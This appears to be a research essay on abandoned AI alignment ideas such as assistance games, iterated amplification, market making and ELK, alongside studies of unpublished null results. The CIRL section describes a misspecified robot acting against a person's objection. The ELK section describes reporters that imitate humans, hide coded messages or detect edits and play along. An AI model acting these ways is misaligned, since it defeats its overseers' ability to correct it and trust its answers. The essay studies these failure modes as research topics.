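The respondent is right about the general resemblance, but "reinvention" is a better word than "absorption", because developers did not carry over Taylor's theory or its guarantee. The KL penalty also doesn't explain why theorists stopped writing about quantilizers, if they did. Only Taylor and the others who worked on them could explain that, and calling it "silent fading" without searching their later writing would be a guess.

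### Assistance games

In an assistance game, part of the problem the machine has to solve is its own uncertainty about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues introduced the main version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in 2016.

A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, their actions a_H and a_R, and the person's preferences θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Since the robot scores well only if the person does, it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

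Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets a person who always chooses correctly decide, the expected value is 6. The robot defers because it expects the person to choose better than it would, so it doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey.

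Critics of CIRL have focused on how heavily it depends on the robot's model of the person. Suppose the designers had made the robot 95% sure that the action was worth +10 and had told it that people choose wrongly 20% of the time. The robot would then estimate that acting at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 7.4, so it would act even if the action was harmful and the person was about to object. More observation may not help, because if the designers gave the person's true preferences a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

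This objection to CIRL comes from the LessWrong thread. LessWrong posters may have largely abandoned the idea, but academic work has continued. Turner's 2022 workshop paper, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, used an assistance game to justify impact penalties, another supposedly abandoned idea. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, published AssistanceZero, a method for training an assistant to help a player build houses in Minecraft when the assistant doesn't know the design in advance.

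Evidence from 2026 is weaker. Overman and Bayati cite Hadfield-Menell's work on off-switches, but as background. Still, AssistanceZero, a substantial project from 2025, shows that the topic had not ended nine years after it began, whatever its standing among alignment researchers. It does not fully answer the misspecification objection, because a game has a limited set of possible designs and real people's preferences are much harder to list.

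### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge. It alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person H splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model M, and combines the answers. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly:

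Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ))

The new model then helps the person with still harder questions. If each question splits into ten and this repeats four levels deep, the final answer depends on 10,000 small questions, each easy enough for a person to check. Researchers hoped the system would become far more capable than the person while the person would still approve of every step.

Small errors could ruin this scheme. If an answer needs 100 pieces and each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time. The scheme therefore needs a way to catch mistakes as well as a way to split questions.

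Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the main experimental paper on iterated amplification in 2018. They trained models on simple algorithmic tasks, using a program instead of a person to break each task into smaller questions. This tested the training loop but not factored cognition, the assumption that real questions can be split into pieces that people can answer separately.

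Ought, a non-profit research group, tested the method on people. In an experiment reported in January 2020, each participant judged whether a single step of an argument about a film review was sound, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some false arguments by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were sound. Ought concluded that the method was brittle in its existing form, even for short arguments, and suggested changes to the guidelines and the kinds of evidence. This published negative result was limited, because longer arguments or better instructions might have changed the outcome.

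Ought continued to work on decomposition, using language models in place of people. In 2023 its researchers published a method that splits questions about scientific papers among several calls to a model, and Ought's research assistant software, Elicit, became a separate company. Work on decomposition continued after this change, but its purpose had shifted from testing a theory of alignment towards making a useful tool.

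Richard Ngo gave a harsher account of the wider agenda in his 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*. He recalled three proposals from around 2018 for supervising very capable systems: amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling (in which people use AI assistants to help judge another system's work). He said the three possibly amounted to the same thing. Alignment researchers discussed amplification by far the most.

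Ngo's central claim is that whatever merits these theories had were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their authors went on to do, which was RLHF. For example, Christiano's arguments for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers that followed added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. The authors had justified RLHF as a first step towards more principled oversight, but "to a first approximation," Ngo wrote, "this next thing never came." He knew of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither made much progress.

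If Ngo is right, amplification had no announced ending because its supporters regarded RLHF as part of the same plan and did not think they were leaving. The later steps of that plan never came, but nobody had stopped at any particular point.

Ngo was in a good position to see some of this, having joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. But his description of the agenda as mainly a justification for engineering also supports his essay's argument that alignment researchers at the leading companies sped up AI development while telling themselves they were making it safer. He also shares Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that amplification hides the hard part in the interactions between the many copies.

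The opposing view is that amplification continues within scalable oversight research. Overman and Bayati describe a rich body of work on supervising stronger systems with weaker ones, and include iterated amplification alongside debate and newer methods. The respondent who defended market making in the LessWrong thread likewise thought researchers were struggling to make any of these techniques work, which suggests they had not given up on them.

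In their survey of the literature, Overman and Bayati cite papers on debate and its relatives from 2018, 2024 and 2025, but only one paper each on amplification and recursive reward modelling, both from 2018. This suggests that in 2026 amplification was closer to a precursor than an active method, though a single survey can miss things and later researchers may use decomposition without the old name. Ngo allows that something important in Christiano's later work on heuristic arguments, a way of explaining what neural networks do, may have grown out of amplification, but he counts it as a separate line.

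Both sides could accept that the general aim survived and that the specific recursion mostly did not. They disagree about whether the later work was faithful enough to that aim to count as its continuation. A newcomer would learn more from the technical question of whether anyone has shown that errors stay under control over a long chain of decomposition and distillation. Neither Ought's experiment nor the 2018 paper showed that.

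### Market making, which was never a wave

Evan Hubinger proposed market making in a single forum post in 2020. In his proposal, one model predicts what a person will eventually believe about a question. A second model searches for the argument that will change this prediction the most, and the person reads it. This repeats until no further argument changes the prediction.

Suppose market making is used to judge whether a bridge is safe, and the first model predicts that a person will end up 60% confident that it is. The second model points to a report of corrosion, and the prediction falls to 30%. The second model then points out that engineers have repaired the damage, and the prediction rises to 80%. If nothing else moves it much, 80% is the answer. The first model does best by anticipating both facts from the start, so after enough training it should predict what the person would think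 after hearing every relevant argument. But the second model could find arguments that are persuasive and false, which is also a weakness of debate.

The user who put market making on the list of abandoned ideas conceded that it was only one post. A proposal that never attracted many researchers was not a wave, so it can't be an example of how waves end. Most proposals in any field get little follow-up, and the lack of a postmortem for one of them is almost no evidence of how well researchers record failure. Lists of abandoned ideas look more alarming than they should when they mix such proposals with agendas that whole teams worked on for years.

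### How the five cases sort

| Idea | Reason on record for leaving | What continued | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Turner's retrospectives of 2022 and 2024 | A version for language-model agents in 2026 | Announced ending for Turner's own work |
| Quantilizers | None established | The KL penalty, apparently an independent invention | Unsettled |
| Assistance games | Misspecification, from one forum reply | Academic research, at least to 2025 | Not ended |
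| Iterated amplification | Ngo's account, as an observer | Research on scalable oversight | Absorption, though Ngo would dispute how much survived |
| Market making | None needed | Little sign of a following | Never a wave |

None of the five ideas is a certain case of silent fading. Quantilizers come closest, but someone who worked on them may have made a statement about why that work ended. Turner's reasons were public, but readers had to know to look on his personal site.

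Reasons can also surface years later. The 2024 survey listed the Alignment of Complex Systems Group's project on interactions between language models as inactive, without saying why. In 2026, a commenter on *What just happened?* who had been at the group's first retreat said it had struggled to keep people and get funding, which may explain why the project became inactive. The same commenter said that in early 2023 the group had deliberately not written up some ideas, such as giving language models a scratchpad to think in, because publishing them might have made AI systems more capable. The lack of a written record of that discussion therefore had nothing to do with failure.

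Turner's 2024 reflections contain the best argument that letting an idea fade can be sound judgement. A method can become unnecessary without failing. AUP did what its inventors wanted in the games they tested, and more experiments of that kind could not have shown that future robots would probably understand what "clean the room" means. Turner's view of the systems that would need the method had changed. A paper reporting this would have taken months to write and would have contained no new result about AUP. He went on to develop steering vectors, a way to edit a model's activations that takes little compute, and by his own account they inspired dozens of follow-up papers. When he looked back in 2022 on his work on impact measures, he regretted having stayed with it too long.

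A researcher who waits for proof before leaving a topic may therefore waste more time than a careful postmortem would save for others. But this argument relies on a forecast, and forecasts about AI have often been wrong. Turner thought that AUP might still help make language-model agents check with people before taking drastic actions, or that simply asking the agents to check might be enough. He explained in only a few paragraphs which of his assumptions had changed. A newcomer can also learn from them that AUP would deserve another look if agents that understand a request perfectly well still do large things nobody asked for.

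## How often null results are written up

Alexander Turner wrote about why he gave up on impact measures. Histories like his can't show how often researchers stop and write nothing, because they start from ideas that somebody remembered. Measuring that requires listing projects before anyone knows the results, then trying to find out what happened to each one. Social scientists have had such lists for years.

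### Experiments followed from approval to publication

The best-known study of this kind, *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014), followed experiments from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition. In a typical experiment, randomly chosen respondents see a different image or a differently worded question.

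Reviewers had approved every TESS proposal, so poor design is unlikely to explain why a study went unpublished. One survey company ran nearly all the experiments. TESS required samples large enough to detect a plausible effect, so its null results are less likely to be inconclusive.

The researchers looked for papers from 249 experiments run between 2002 and 2012, and emailed the authors about more than 100 experiments that they could not trace. They learned the results and fate of 221. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most were not supported, and mixed otherwise.

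| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null ones to be published, mostly because authors wrote up null results less often. Among results that were written up, 10 of 17 null ones (59%) and 56 of 87 strong ones (64%) were published. If authors had written up null results as often as strong ones, and the 59% publication rate had held, the publication gap would have shrunk from 41 percentage points to about 5.

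But the 59% comes from only 17 papers, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 78%. Authors may also have written up only the null results they thought a journal would accept, so the similar rates do not prove that editors were indifferent to the outcome.

Franco and colleagues also sorted 26 detailed emails from researchers who had found a null result and written no paper. Fifteen said they had dropped the project because null results had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had given the paper a lower priority and moved on to other work.

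The last two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, but with smaller and less representative samples. Anyone who read those papers would have been misled about the evidence, because the larger experiment had a null result and went unpublished.

### A later group of applicants

In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, including rejected applicants. They received 544 responses about 794 applications. Rejected applicants could still run their experiments on cheaper samples, and 74% said they had pursued the project. The table covers everyone who analysed data.

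| Applicant and main result | Responses | Never written up | Written, not submitted | Submitted, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, not significant | 46 | 28% | 15% | 11% | 46% |
| Funded, significant | 61 | 8% | 0% | 16% | 75% |
| Turned down, not significant | 97 | 41% | 13% | 9% | 36% |
| Turned down, significant | 171 | 13% | 7% | 22% | 57% |

Journals again do not seem responsible for the shortage of published null results. Among TESS-funded researchers who submitted a paper, 81% of those with non-significant results got it published, compared with 82% of those with significant results. Among researchers TESS had turned down, submitted papers with non-significant results were published slightly more often than those with significant results.

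The share of null results that funded researchers never wrote up appears to have fallen from 65% to 28%. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, the version of the study published in 2025, also reports a substantial fall and suggests that researchers had come to take null results more seriously.

Part of the fall may come from a difference in how the two studies classified results. The earlier study had a separate category for mixed results, while Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance. Some results that would once have counted as mixed must now count as non-significant, and authors had always written up most of those. If every mixed result in the earlier study had counted as non-significant, the share of non-significant results left unwritten would have been 32% instead of 65%. This assumption is extreme, because the main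 hypothesis probably did reach significance in many mixed studies, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the categories.

The survey also found that rejected applicants were more likely to keep going if they had more time for research. Their predicted chance of doing so rose from 71% at the 25th percentile of research time to 82% at the 75th. The size of their research budget apparently made no difference.

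### Why Registered Reports find so many more null results

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and method before anyone has the results, and commits at that point to publishing the paper. Neither the authors nor the editors can then drop the study just because they dislike the outcome.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Unpublished studies could explain this whole gap only if null results were much less likely to be published than positive ones.

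Suppose 44% of ordinary studies came out positive. If researchers and journals filtered them as strongly as in the first TESS study, where 62% of strong results and 21% of null ones were published, about 70% of the published papers would be positive. To reach 96%, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. The filter may well be stronger for studies that are easier to set up than TESS experiments, which took effort to win, but other factors probably also contribute to the 96% figure.

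A null result can be turned into a positive one within a single study, leaving no unpublished study behind. If a researcher measures five unrelated outcomes and there is no real effect on any of them, there is still a 23% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test, and the researcher can then build the paper around that outcome. Registered Reports make this much harder because researchers must name their main test in advance.

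The two groups of papers may also test different kinds of claims. Researchers can choose a Registered Report for a claim they already doubt, such as a famous finding they want to repeat, and an ordinary paper for an effect that has shown up in a pilot. Registered Reports would then contain more null results even if nobody hid one. For the same reason, 44% is not a good estimate of how often ordinary psychology studies succeed.

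Null results are similarly scarce in political science, and the scarcity is just as hard to explain. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to code 101,475 articles from 156 journals. Among articles that used statistical methods, fewer than 2% had abstracts reporting only null findings, while over 90% highlighted at least one significant result.

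The model used by Briggs and colleagues implies that significant results are between ten and a hundred times as likely as null ones to enter the published record. That is far above the factor of three in the first TESS study, but the two numbers measure different things. The newer factor also rises when an author puts a significant result in the abstract and a null one in an appendix, although the null result is technically in print. Briggs and colleagues say they cannot separate what authors do from what journals do. Their estimate also depends on assumptions about how often political scientists study real effects and how often their tests detect them.

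If a study was never published, someone trying to avoid a dead end could still ask its author about it. But when a null result has turned into a positive paper, even a thorough search will find only the positive paper.

### Weak baselines in machine learning

A failed method can also be published as a success if researchers compare it with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. According to Lee, they found that 93% of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. That leaves about 16 of roughly 76 claims resting on a fair comparison.

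As a hypothetical example, a neural network solves an equation in one second with an error of 1%, while a standard solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.01%. The network seems 100 times faster. But if the standard solver can reach a 1% error in half a second on a coarser grid, the network is half as fast at the same accuracy.

A weak baseline doesn't prove that a method would lose to a strong one. Some of the other 60 or so methods may be as good as their developers claimed. McGreivy and Hakim nonetheless concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning fails to beat the baseline. That is a reasonable inference from such a lopsided literature, but they counted only published articles and had no list of abandoned projects. Kantamneni and colleagues ran into the problem of weak baselines in their own work, when the advantages they had found for SAE probes disappeared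 as they improved the baselines.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha looked for the missing results in another way. In theory, a classifier should get better, or at least no worse, as it learns from more data. But in published studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders, the reported accuracy tends to fall as the sample grows. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, model the accuracy y that a team obtains with a sample of size n as

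y(n) = A + αn^β + w(n)

where A is the best accuracy the field could reach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the second term is a shortfall that shrinks as n grows. The last term, w, is random noise whose spread is proportional to 1/√n, and whose average is above zero if teams tune their methods on the test data. A team publishes only if y(n) is above some threshold.

Suppose many teams each test a classifier whose true accuracy is 70%, and publish only if it scores above 75%. With 50 test cases, about 22% of the teams will pass that threshold by luck, and their published scores will average about 79%. With 1,000 test cases, almost none will pass. Readers would therefore see mostly small studies with inflated scores and almost none of the large ones.

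Saidi and colleagues fitted their model to published accuracies and compared its corrected estimates with the results of large studies that came out later. For Alzheimer's disease, the model estimated 88%, with an interval from 84% to 96%, and a study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91%. The estimate for schizophrenia also agreed with a later study. For autism, the model estimated 87%, with an interval from 80% to 93%, but a study with a sample of 1,026 reported only 75%. The correction can therefore be far off, and it estimates how inflated the published scores are, not how many projects went unpublished.

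The position paper by Karl and colleagues gives no rate either, but it helps explain why one is hard to get in machine learning. They write that preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before running a study, has not caught on there, partly because the field moves fast and plans often need to change. Without filed plans or something like the TESS archive, nobody has a list of started projects to check against the published ones.

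### What researchers say about their null results

The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers from 166 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Just over half remembered a project with mostly or entirely null results. Of these, 68% had shared such results in some way, or tried to, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

These figures are shares of researchers, not of studies, so someone who has had ten null results and mentioned one at a conference counts as having shared. The sample probably over-represents people who are open about null results, because Springer Nature recruited through its own websites and mailing lists, and people with strong feelings about the subject were more likely to answer. The survey also accepted only researchers who had published before and expected to publish again, which excludes many of the people most relevant here, those who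 gave up on a topic and left research.

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of the survey report, covers 1,489 respondents who thought null results were important but had never tried to share their own. Their most common concern was that journals were unlikely to accept the results (69%), followed by not knowing which journal to try (52%). Fewer worried that their peers would think less of them (21%) or that they would feel embarrassed (16%). Only 4% doubted that sharing was very useful.

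Their pessimism looks exaggerated, as it did for the TESS authors. Among 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their latest one. That figure includes papers accepted only after a long struggle. One medical researcher went through a dozen journals and had to make the paper sound less negative before one would take it. The survey didn't cover how many attempts a positive paper needs, so it can't show how much harder null results are to publish.

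Some null results are useful even if they never reach a journal. According to another chapter, *Current practices*, the most popular ways to share them included conference talks and private conversations or emails, each used by 32%. In *The benefits of sharing null results*, 13% of all respondents said they had cancelled planned research to avoid repeating someone else's null result. Private warnings help people who already know the right colleagues, which newcomers usually don't.

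### What carries over to alignment

The percentages above don't apply to alignment, where researchers often build and test methods instead of running surveys with a fixed hypothesis. The stage at which results disappear is more likely to be similar, because authors in both TESS studies gave up before a journal could reject them, and that isn't specific to survey research.

Alignment researchers have less reason to worry about journal rejection, because they can post a rough account on a forum, as Google DeepMind did with its SAE experiments. The reason that 15 of the 26 TESS authors gave should therefore apply less to them. But the nine authors who had turned to other projects would probably not have written a forum post either. Fear of looking foolish could be stronger on a forum, where future employers and funders may be among the first to comment.

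Short fellowships probably make null results even less likely to be written up. If a three-month project fails in its tenth week, the fellow has little time left to find out why, and a new, more promising result will look better on the next application. Rejected TESS applicants kept going because they had time for research, and fellows have very little of it once their funding ends. In the Springer Nature survey, 59% of early-career researchers with null results had shared them or tried to, compared with 75% of senior ones. Part of that gap is because senior researchers have had more null results to share.

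Confidentiality is a harder barrier. Among the researchers in the survey who had never shared their null results, 9% said their institution or funder did not allow it. Most respondents worked at universities and only 4% at companies, so the figure is weak evidence about AI developers. Much alignment research happens inside AI companies, where reporting a failed safety method might reveal something about an unreleased model. Competition may also discourage publication. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which researchers are better off publishing negative results when rivalry is mild, but not in a winner-takes-all race.

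New models come out so often that the one a team studied can be out of date by the time the experiment is finished. A positive result is still worth writing up, because the method might work on the next model too. But if the result is negative, readers can object that a newer model would have done better, and the team may not have the time or money to check. This could discourage people from writing up the failures that newcomers with small budgets, working on small or old models, are most likely to repeat.

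Together, these pressures could make null results more or less likely to go unpublished in alignment than in social science. Easy posting probably helps independent researchers and university groups most. It helps much less for company staff, who need permission to publish, and for fellows whose time has run out.

Replacing this guesswork with a number would require an equivalent of the TESS archive. This could be a list of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual alignment researchers, or of projects from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. A follow-up study could then look for papers, posts and code from each project on either list.

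Projects with no public output would be hard to classify, because failure is only one reason for silence. Suppose 40 of 100 fellowship projects have produced nothing public after a year. Perhaps 15 failed, 15 stopped when the fellow took a job, and 10 are still under review. Counting all 40 as unpublished null results would then give a figure nearly three times too high. That count would also miss any failures that fellows had presented as modest successes.

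In psychology, *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* examined 169 studies registered on a public site, the Open Science Framework, and found that 104 (61.5%) had been shared after at least four years. When asked why the rest had not been shared, researchers most often gave practical reasons, such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and then rejection by reviewers.

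A follow-up study in alignment would therefore have to ask researchers whether they finished the experiment and what they found, not just count their papers. It would also have to wait until papers under review had come out, but not so long that researchers had left the field and forgotten the details.

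## Whether newcomers repeat dead ends: a model and the observations

The harm from an unpublished failure depends on how many other researchers would repeat the work and whether a written record would have stopped them. Nobody has measured either for alignment research, but a simple model shows how large the waste could be.

### The cost of an unrecorded failure

Suppose an idea cannot work, and every researcher who tries it spends four months finding this out. Each of them then writes up the failure with probability w. If attempts come one after another and stop as soon as a record exists, the average number of attempts is

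1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + … = 1/w

Each later attempt happens only if none of the earlier researchers wrote anything. Somebody had to make the first attempt, so the avoidable work is 4 × (1/w − 1) person-months. If w is 0.2, researchers on average try the idea five times and waste 16 person-months. If w is 0.8, they waste an average of one person-month.

The same formula gives the time saved by a single write-up. When w is 0.2, a failure that isn't written up leads to five more attempts by others on average, so writing it up saves 20 months. When w is 0.8, it saves five months. A write-up therefore saves the most time in fields where few researchers write up their failures.

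These numbers are invented, and the model overstates the benefit of record-keeping in several ways. It assumes that new people who want to try the idea keep arriving. If only three people would ever have tried it, the avoidable time at w = 0.2 falls from 16 months to about six. The model also assumes that attempts come one at a time, but they are likely to overlap in a research wave. If five teams start in the same month, four of the attempts are redundant whatever anyone writes afterwards.

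The assumption that everyone reads the record matters even more. The table shows the avoidable person-months when ten people consider the idea one after another, both if each person always finds and heeds an existing record and if each does so half the time.

| Chance that a failure is written up | Everyone finds and heeds the record | Half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 18.5 |

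A field wastes more time if it writes up 80% of its failures and reaches only half of its newcomers than if it writes up 20% and reaches all of them. Persuading more people to publish failures does little good if newcomers don't find or believe the results.

Finally, the model treats every failure as conclusive. If the first team made a mistake, a second attempt is not a waste.

### What silence tells a newcomer

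A newcomer who searches for an idea and finds nothing published on it still learns something. Suppose 30% of ideas of a certain kind work, anyone who tries a workable idea succeeds, and researchers publish 90% of their successes and 20% of their failures. The 20% figure is close to the share of null results that the first TESS study found had been published, and the other figures are invented.

Suppose that 100 ideas are known to have been tried, and that 30 worked and 70 failed. Three of the successes and 56 of the failures went unpublished. Only three of the 59 ideas with no published result work, so if an idea is known to have been tried but has no published result, the chance that it works drops from 30% to about 5%.

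Newcomers rarely know whether anyone has already tried their idea. If we add another 100 ideas that nobody has tried, 30 of which work, then 159 ideas have no published result, and 33 of those (about 21%) work. A newcomer who thinks there was an even chance of an earlier attempt should therefore lower their estimate that the idea works from 30% to 21%.

Asking an experienced researcher whether anyone has tried an idea could therefore help a good deal. If someone has tried it and nobody heard how it went, the estimate drops to 5%, while a reliable no returns it to 30%. Newcomers without contacts stay at 21%, and may spend months on an idea that a well-connected colleague would have dropped after one conversation.

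Silence is good evidence that an attempt failed only if successes are much easier to find than failures. If a secretive group publishes 30% of its successes and 20% of its failures, silence after a known attempt lowers the chance that it succeeded only slightly, from 30% to 27%. MIRI's secrecy made its silences similarly hard to interpret.

Silence can also lead people to make the opposite mistake. If everyone thinks less of an idea because somebody has probably tried it, a good idea may go untried for years.

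### Competitors who keep dead ends secret

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) studies both problems in a model of two competing firms. The firms start on the same risky line of research, which either contains a valuable discovery or is a dead end, and each firm learns which at a random moment. A safer line offers a smaller but certain prize. The first firm to make a discovery on either line takes the whole prize for that line. Successes are public, but a firm cannot see which line its rival is working on or whether the rival has hit a dead end.

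A firm that finds the dead end moves to the safe line and tells nobody, because if the rival knew, it would move too and compete for the same prize. The rival carries on with research that cannot succeed. But the rival can also draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a firm starts with a probability μ₀ that the risky line is good, and its rival makes discoveries at a rate λ per month. After t months in which neither firm has discovered anything that the first firm knows of, its probability falls to

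μ(t) = μ₀ / [1 + (1 − μ₀)λt]

If the line is good, a silent rival has found nothing yet. If the line is a dead end, a silent rival may have found nothing yet, or may have discovered the dead end and quietly switched to the safe line. The second explanation becomes more likely with time, so the firm becomes more pessimistic about the line.

In Akcigit and Liu's example, which uses figures from the pharmaceutical industry, the slower firm's confidence in the risky line starts at about 17%, drops to 10% after a year and is below 6% after three. At that point the firm gives up, even if the line is good and the faster firm has found nothing wrong with it. Secrecy therefore causes waste both when firms stay too long on dead ends and when they abandon good research too early.

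In this example, the two firms together spend 14.9 years of risky research for every successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared their findings. Not sharing raises the cost from $382 million to $499 million. The size of the safe prize hardly matters. Even if the safe line brings in only $1 more than it costs, the two firms lose 12% of the value they could have created together. If it brings in nothing, they have no reason to hide anything. These figures are from 2013, and some may have changed in the final version of the paper, which Akcigit and Liu published in 2016.

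The 2013 version also calculates how much firms would need to be paid to disclose dead ends. A mediator could require a firm to pay its rival for a verified report of one. When the safe line's net return is $10 million, payments of $4.7 million to the slower firm and $1.8 million to the faster one would be enough. The economists did not propose this as a practical scheme, partly because the right payments depend on details of the model that nobody would know in real life.

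The model fits alignment research only in part. An independent researcher who gives up on a method usually has little to gain from letting others waste time on it, and many would be glad if someone else solved the problem. The incentives are closer to the model's when AI companies compete, or when fellows apply for the same few jobs and benefit from keeping a promising topic to themselves. But the reason for a rival's silence doesn't change the calculation, because a researcher who was too busy to write up a failure leaves a colleague just as uncertain as one who hid it on purpose.

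### How unpublished failures make false claims look true

Newcomers can also go wrong by building on a published success that was a fluke. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a scientific community comes to accept a claim. In the model, researchers test the claim repeatedly and publish every result in its favour, but only a fraction of the results against it. Readers update their belief after each publication without allowing for the missing results. The process stops when readers are nearly certain that the claim is true or that it is false.

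Suppose a test wrongly supports a false claim 5% of the time and wrongly counts against a true claim 40% of the time. A published result in favour then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 (0.60/0.05), while a result against it multiplies them by about 0.42 (0.40/0.95).

Suppose researchers test a false claim 20 times and get one favourable result and 19 unfavourable ones. If they publish the favourable result and two of the others, the odds are multiplied by 12 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 2.1, so readers become more confident in the claim. If they publish four unfavourable results instead of two, the odds fall to 38% of their starting value.

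Nissen and colleagues found a similar threshold. With these error rates and a demanding standard of proof, a false claim is likely to be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. In the best real data they could find, from registered trials of antidepressants, negative studies were published at little more than 10% of the rate of positive ones.

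Asking for more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't solve the problem. If the average publication pushes readers towards the wrong answer, more publications only make them surer of it. It helps more if a claim's popularity makes negative results surprising and therefore easier to publish. The conference paper on sparse autoencoders by Kantamneni and colleagues fits this pattern.

The model assumes that researchers test a claim until it is settled, but Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people lose interest and might abandon many false claims. The early favourable papers would then stay in the literature with the claim unsettled. A newcomer who found them years later would have good reason to think that the method worked and that nobody had followed it up.

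### ARC's prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that was close to an experiment on how people repeat one another's ideas. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect its internal knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had set out the problem at length. Contrast-consistent search was also meant to help with it.

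The main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. A thief might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor's internal activations might contain information about the screen even though a person watching the video would not know it was there. The designers therefore train a reporter, which reads those activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

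People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that truthfully translates the predictor's knowledge gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video fools the person. Contestants had to find a training method that would produce the truthful reporter rather than the one that imitates people.

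The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had described. A counterexample was an imagined but possible case in which the strategy would produce the wrong reporter. The rules therefore gave entrants a list of known failures and a strong financial reason to read it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The number and quality of the entries surprised the judges. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and the judges had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". They could sort about 90% of the proposals into families that shared a counterexample. The table shows how many individuals or teams ARC named under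 each of the six strategies it used to list the winners.

| Strategy | Names listed | Main counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI | 16 | The reporter hides coded messages in its answers |
| Penalise a reporter for reading too much of the predictor | 6 | Guessing what a person will believe may take less information than finding the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | 3 | A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world |
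| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The compression may itself work by imitating a person |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | 1 | A tiny change in the predictor's activations may stand for a large change in the world |
| Edit the predictor's state and check that the reporter's answers stay plausible | 1 | The reporter detects the edit and plays along |

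More than half of the names are in the first row. Many contestants noticed that truthful answers carry a lot of information and proposed to reward the reporter if a second AI could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's activations. But a reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, whatever it claimed about the diamond. Contestants responded by allowing only short answers that were consistent with one another. ARC then imagined a reporter that hid its messages in details nobody could check, such as what was happening on the far side of the moon. Such obvious cases are easy to exclude, but whenever somebody may have tampered with the camera, the video leaves many natural questions open.

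The contest shows that capable people working separately will often have the same idea, but it is less clear what a better record would have changed. The prizewinners had got past the published counterexamples, so they were mostly repeating one another and whatever the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had considered without publishing. They also worked at roughly the same time. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC reported on 30 proposals from 25 people and said it would summarize the proposals and their counterexamples only after the final deadline. If ARC had released the first summaries immediately, some later entrants might have tried something else.

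One winner's comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* suggests that openness helped where it existed. He estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without reading an earlier public comment by Scott Viteri, and he proposed giving Viteri a quarter of his prize. Akcigit and Liu describe a more open arrangement in mathematics, the Polymath Project. Its 27 participants posted more than 800 comments on a shared blog, where they could see each failed attempt as it happened, and solved a difficult problem in 37 days.

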